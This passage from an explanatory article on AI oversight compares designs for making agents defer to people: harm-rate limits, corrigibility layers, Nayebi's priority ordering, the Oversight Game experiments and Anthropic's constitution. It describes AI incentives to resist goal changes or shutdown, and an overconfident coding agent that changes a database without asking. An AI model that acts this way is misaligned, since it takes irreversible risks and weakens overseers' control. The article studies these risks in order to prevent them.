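| No limit | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rate stayed close to the tolerated one, but with a tolerated rate of 5%, the agent solved only half as many problems as it did without a limit. In a text-based adventure game, however, an agent with a tolerated rate of 15% scored about as well as an unrestricted agent, and it broke ethical rules in 12.7% of its moves instead of 21.5%.

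The rule requires a default that really is harmless, overseers that rate harmful actions differently from the default, and someone to report the harm. If reports arrive late, the agent can keep doing harm, and in the worst case a delay of 300 actions adds 300 harmful ones. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, since the agent becomes more careful only after something has gone wrong.

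### Deference that does not depend on doubt

In the off-switch game, an AI defers because it is unsure what the human wants. Other researchers have looked for ways to make an AI defer even when it is sure. For example, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for agents of any ability that counteracts their incentive to resist changes to their goals. The hard-coded stop that Carey studied has the same purpose.

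Nayebi's heavily weighted reward for deference is the first of five objectives for the AI, in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid actions that are hard to reverse, and be useful.

A simplified example without the three middle objectives shows why confidence makes no difference. An action's usefulness can range from −100 to 100, and the AI gets 150 for waiting and −150 for acting without approval. Even if the AI is certain that the action is worth 100 and that the engineer will refuse it, waiting gives it 150 and acting gives it −50. Confidence can raise the action's expected usefulness to 100 at most, which is too little to offset the 300-point difference the designer has set between waiting and acting without approval. Nayebi's result therefore holds even if the human makes mistakes.

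A real AI would have to learn these objectives and might do so imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation in a single decision is at most proportional to the combined error in what the AI has learned and how well it plans. So the AI's confidence in its plan no longer matters, but its understanding of what counts as waiting for approval does.

Waiting for approval also does not ensure a good result. Nayebi's proof that people benefit relies on Carey and Everitt's condition that the human is vigilant, and an engineer who approves everything is not vigilant.

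An AI that waits for approval before every action would be tiresome, like a household robot that asks about each mug. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) studied how an agent and a person could learn when asking is worthwhile. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Both receive the same score, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing.

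With this shared score, the agent can't gain by acting more independently unless the person gains too. Overman and Bayati prove a version of this for some games in which the agent's and the person's scores differ, provided the person doesn't benefit merely from being asked. Neither result requires the agent to be unsure of the person's preferences.

However, the theorem is about the agent's actual gains, and an overconfident agent can misjudge them. In one of the paper's simulations, an unsafe action had a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing had a penalty of 0.1 each. Considering only the current step, asking is worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. An agent that estimated a 1% risk as 0.1% wouldn't ask.

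In their main experiment, Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model on 114 scenarios, with one copy acting as the agent and the other as the person. In a typical scenario, a user told the agent to place a trade without saying what to buy or how much. On 30 new scenarios, the agent asked the person at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The new scenarios came from the same collection as the training ones, so the results do not show how often the agent would recognise an unfamiliar kind of risk. No real people took part in the experiment.

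Anthropic takes another approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage, or resist being shut down or retrained.

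Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might be right in such cases, and might even know that it is. But people don't have Claude's evidence and cannot yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to tell justified confidence from overconfidence. Anthropic therefore accepts the loss in cases where Claude would have been right. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants its training to achieve, so it doesn't show whether Claude behaves this way.

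### When the AI is overconfident and does not know it

These designs would affect the agent in the database example very differently. That agent put the chance of destroying a company's records at 0.01% when it was really 1%, so it did not ask the engineer.

Training with the Brier penalty would hardly affect this agent. Claiming 99.99% instead of 99% adds about 0.0001 to the average penalty, 1/400 of what claiming 85% instead of 65% adds. The logarithmic score is much more sensitive to errors like the first, penalising it by about 0.036 and the second by about 0.12. Developers can't simply add this score to the reward for right answers, because the combined reward can favour wrong answers. They could use it to train a separate model to estimate confidence, as Damani and colleagues did for comparison.

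The agent's record would not help much either. Acting alone becomes better only when the chance of a loss is below 1 in 950, and to be 95% sure of that from experience, the company would need to see about 2,850 such changes in a row without a loss.

The agent with golden handcuffs would probably leave the first such change to a mentor, because it would be new. But after mentors had made enough of these changes without a loss, the agent would no longer consider them new and would start making them itself, although each would still have a 1% chance of destroying the records. The agent's caution about unfamiliar actions wouldn't protect against familiar ones that are more dangerous than they look.

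Under the rule that adjusts caution after losses, the agent would keep making changes until it destroyed some records. If the company tolerated harm in 1% of actions, the agent would not become more careful in the long run, because its rate of harm would already be within the limit. If the company tolerated only 0.1%, the agent would need 999 harmless actions to undo the effect of one loss. The stricter limit would prevent most later losses, but not the first.

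An agent that must wait for approval would ask before the first change, so it would protect the company even if it never discovered that it was overconfident. Asking gains the company about 4.3 per change if the agent is wrong about the risk and loses about 0.45 if it is right. The company should therefore require approval if it thinks the chance that the agent is overconfident in this way is more than about 10%.

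That figure rises to about 31% if each question takes up time worth 1 to the company, and to about 49% if questions take up no time but the engineer is wrong 20% of the time instead of 5%. An agent that asks too often could cause both problems by using up the engineer's time and making her less careful.

People can also make worse decisions than the AI they are overseeing. In tests by Shi and colleagues, people corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of the questions but would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.5%, so always taking the human answer would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. More help from an AI doesn't necessarily solve this. People working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but people choosing from a list of answers suggested by Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. The researchers caution that this comparison does not prove the suggestions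 caused the difference.

It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that could do serious or irreversible harm, and to let the agent use corrected estimates for the rest. A wrong estimate then leads only to mistakes that people can recover from and learn from. But if the coding agent decides which actions need approval, its overconfidence matters again, because it might not mention a change with a risk it estimates at 0.01%. The designer can instead require the agent to ask before changing any database that has no recent backup. This rule doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of the risk, and the engineer can check whether the agent has followed it.
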